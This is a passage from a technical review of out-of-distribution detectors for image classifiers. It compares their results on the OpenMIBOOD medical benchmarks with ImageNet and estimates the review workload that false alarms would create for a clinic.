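The best reply comes from work on failure detection. If the aim is to avoid wrong answers, it makes sense to measure uncertainty about the label, and an ambiguous in-distribution photograph may well be worth checking. MSP's results in the studies by Averly and Chao and by Jaeger and colleagues support this.

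But a confident label on an unknown object is also a wrong answer, and MSP and similar detectors often miss it. Li and colleagues tested logit-based detectors on 14 ImageNet classifiers and found that they accepted more than 60% of anomalies on average when they accepted 95% of in-distribution images. Rozumnyi and colleagues also found high miss rates on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

Balachandran describes the finding about mislabelled memos as complementary to this objection. Correcting the labels removes some apparent failures but does not refute the main argument by Li and colleagues.

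### Medical images

The three benchmarks in OpenMIBOOD, by Gutbrod and colleagues, use 14 datasets. Each has its own classifier:

- MIDOG has small crops from microscope slides of tumours. The classifier separates dividing cells from lookalikes and from other tissue.
- PhaKIR has video frames from gallbladder operations, and the classifier names the surgical instrument, if there is one.
- OASIS-3 has brain scans, which the classifier sorts into healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease.

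The test images fall into three categories. Covariate-shifted ID images come from the same task under different conditions, such as a different scanner or surgical smoke. Near-OOD images include other kinds of tumour, unfamiliar instruments and brains with stroke damage. Far-OOD images come from other parts of the body, such as the heart or the eye.

Gutbrod and colleagues want detectors to flag covariate-shifted images, whereas full-spectrum detection requires detectors to accept them. They argue that medical training data are often too limited for a classifier to handle images from a new scanner, so a warning is more useful. They also count CT scans of the OASIS-3 patients as near-OOD, although the possible diagnoses are the same, because they expect a classifier trained on MRI scans to be unreliable on CT. This brings their categories closer to failure detection, except that they rely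 on where they expect the classifier to fail instead of measuring its errors.

Two of their metrics deal with imbalance. The harmonic mean of AUPR-In and AUPR-Out reflects a clinic's need to catch rare anomalies without too many false alarms. The F1 score, which ranges from 74% to 82%, measures the classifier's performance on ID images, not the detectors' performance. It replaces accuracy because some diagnoses and instruments are much more common than others.

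The next table compares near-OOD AUROC, averaged over the three medical benchmarks, with the near-OOD results of Zhang and colleagues on ImageNet-1K.

| Detector | ImageNet-1K | Medical average |
|---|---|---|
| ASH | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| ReAct | 77.4% | 58.7% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 63.9% |
| MaxLogit | 76.5% | 48.7% |
| MSP | 76.0% | 53.2% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 48.8% |
| ODIN | 74.8% | 54.2% |
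| ViM | 72.1% | 80.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1% | 71.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4% | 78.6% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.44. Ten detectors are too few to show that the ranking reverses, but someone who chose ASH for its ImageNet results would have done badly here.

Part of the reason is that classifiers make confident mistakes of the kind Li and colleagues describe. When the PhaKIR classifier called an instrument a grasper, its average confidence was 79% on ID frames and 94% on frames from robotic surgery on pigs. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that feature-based detectors do better because medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, which may keep each class's features closer together.

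Another part of the reason is the definition of an anomaly. One far-OOD set for PhaKIR has 1,000 images of bowel polyps, only ten of which show a surgical instrument. The classifier often labels these images "no instrument" with high confidence, which is correct for 990 of them. If a detector accepts one of the correctly labelled images, OpenMIBOOD counts a mistake, while a test of classifier errors would count a success. This difference may also help explain why Mahalanobis does well in OpenMIBOOD but poorly on tissue images in the study by Jaeger and colleagues.

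The best detector overall was MDSEns, a version of Mahalanobis that combines distances from several layers of the network, with an average near-OOD AUROC of 96.1%. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this result may be misleading. On MIDOG, the detector's AUROC was 99.2% for the original tumour type on other scanners, and at least 98.9% for tumours that differed from the ID data in both type and scanning conditions. It was only 71.5% and 73.8% for two other tumour types imaged with the same equipment and stain as the ID data. MDSEns therefore mostly detects a change of scanner, which a laboratory would normally know about already.

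MDSEns also had access to images that a user might not have. Gutbrod and colleagues tuned all the detectors on separate images from the same near-OOD datasets as the test images, and MDSEns used them to learn how much weight to give each layer.

### The workload for a reviewer

The FPR95 values in Gutbrod and colleagues' paper appear to be false alarm rates. The paper does not estimate how many alarms a clinic would see, but these values allow a rough calculation for an assumed base rate. Suppose a laboratory processes 10,000 cell images a week, of which ten are anomalies. Suppose also that the threshold catches 95% of the anomalies and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each alarm.

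| Detector and anomalies | False alarm rate | False alarms per week | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns, new tumour type and new scanner | 1.2% | 120 | 1 hour |
| MDSEns, new tumour type, same scanner | 84.1% | 8,398 | 70 hours |
| MSP, new tumour type and new scanner | 90.8% | 9,075 | 76 hours |
| MSP, new tumour type, same scanner | 93.6% | 9,354 | 78 hours |

The tumour types in the table are MIDOG's domains 2 and 5. Reviewing a random 95% of the images would take 79 hours, so three of the four rows show little or no practical benefit. In the other row, about one alarm in 14 is correct, which a laboratory might well accept.

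The laboratory cannot choose the one-hour row, however, because it must use the same threshold for every kind of anomaly. At the strict threshold, the reviewer would spend an hour a week but miss most tumours of the unfamiliar type from the usual scanner. A laboratory willing to miss half the anomalies could also have fewer alarms than the table shows.

Even the figure of 120 false alarms a week is uncertain. It comes from three false alarms among 251 ID test images, a result compatible with about 25 to 350 a week. The true uncertainty is larger because those images come from only five slides.

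### What application tests gain and lose

A general benchmark would not have revealed that the best detector mainly recognises scanners. Researchers could see this because they knew the scanner, stain and tumour type behind each image and could compare sets that differed in only one of them. Tests built from an application also use the classifier's real task, so the consequences of an error are easier to recognise.

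The results are harder to apply elsewhere, even within medicine. ViM's near-OOD AUROC is 98% on the brain scans, 81% on the surgical frames and 63% on the tumour cells. On the surgical frames, it does worse on far-OOD images (55%) than on near-OOD ones, the opposite of the usual pattern. All 427 ID test frames in that benchmark come from one operation, so its false alarm rates describe one patient and one surgical team. Each benchmark also has only one trained classifier, and retraining could change the results.

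*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* proposes dividing a detector's gain into a part that remains when the OOD dataset changes and a part that does not. A hospital choosing a detector for unknown conditions should give much more weight to the part that remains.

Outside imaging, success on standard benchmarks may not carry over at all. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors in 264 settings on models that predict the properties of materials. Every detector that used no labelled anomalies had a median AUROC within one percentage point of chance (50%). Classifiers trained with labels averaged only about 54%, so a poor choice of anomaly score cannot explain most of the failure.
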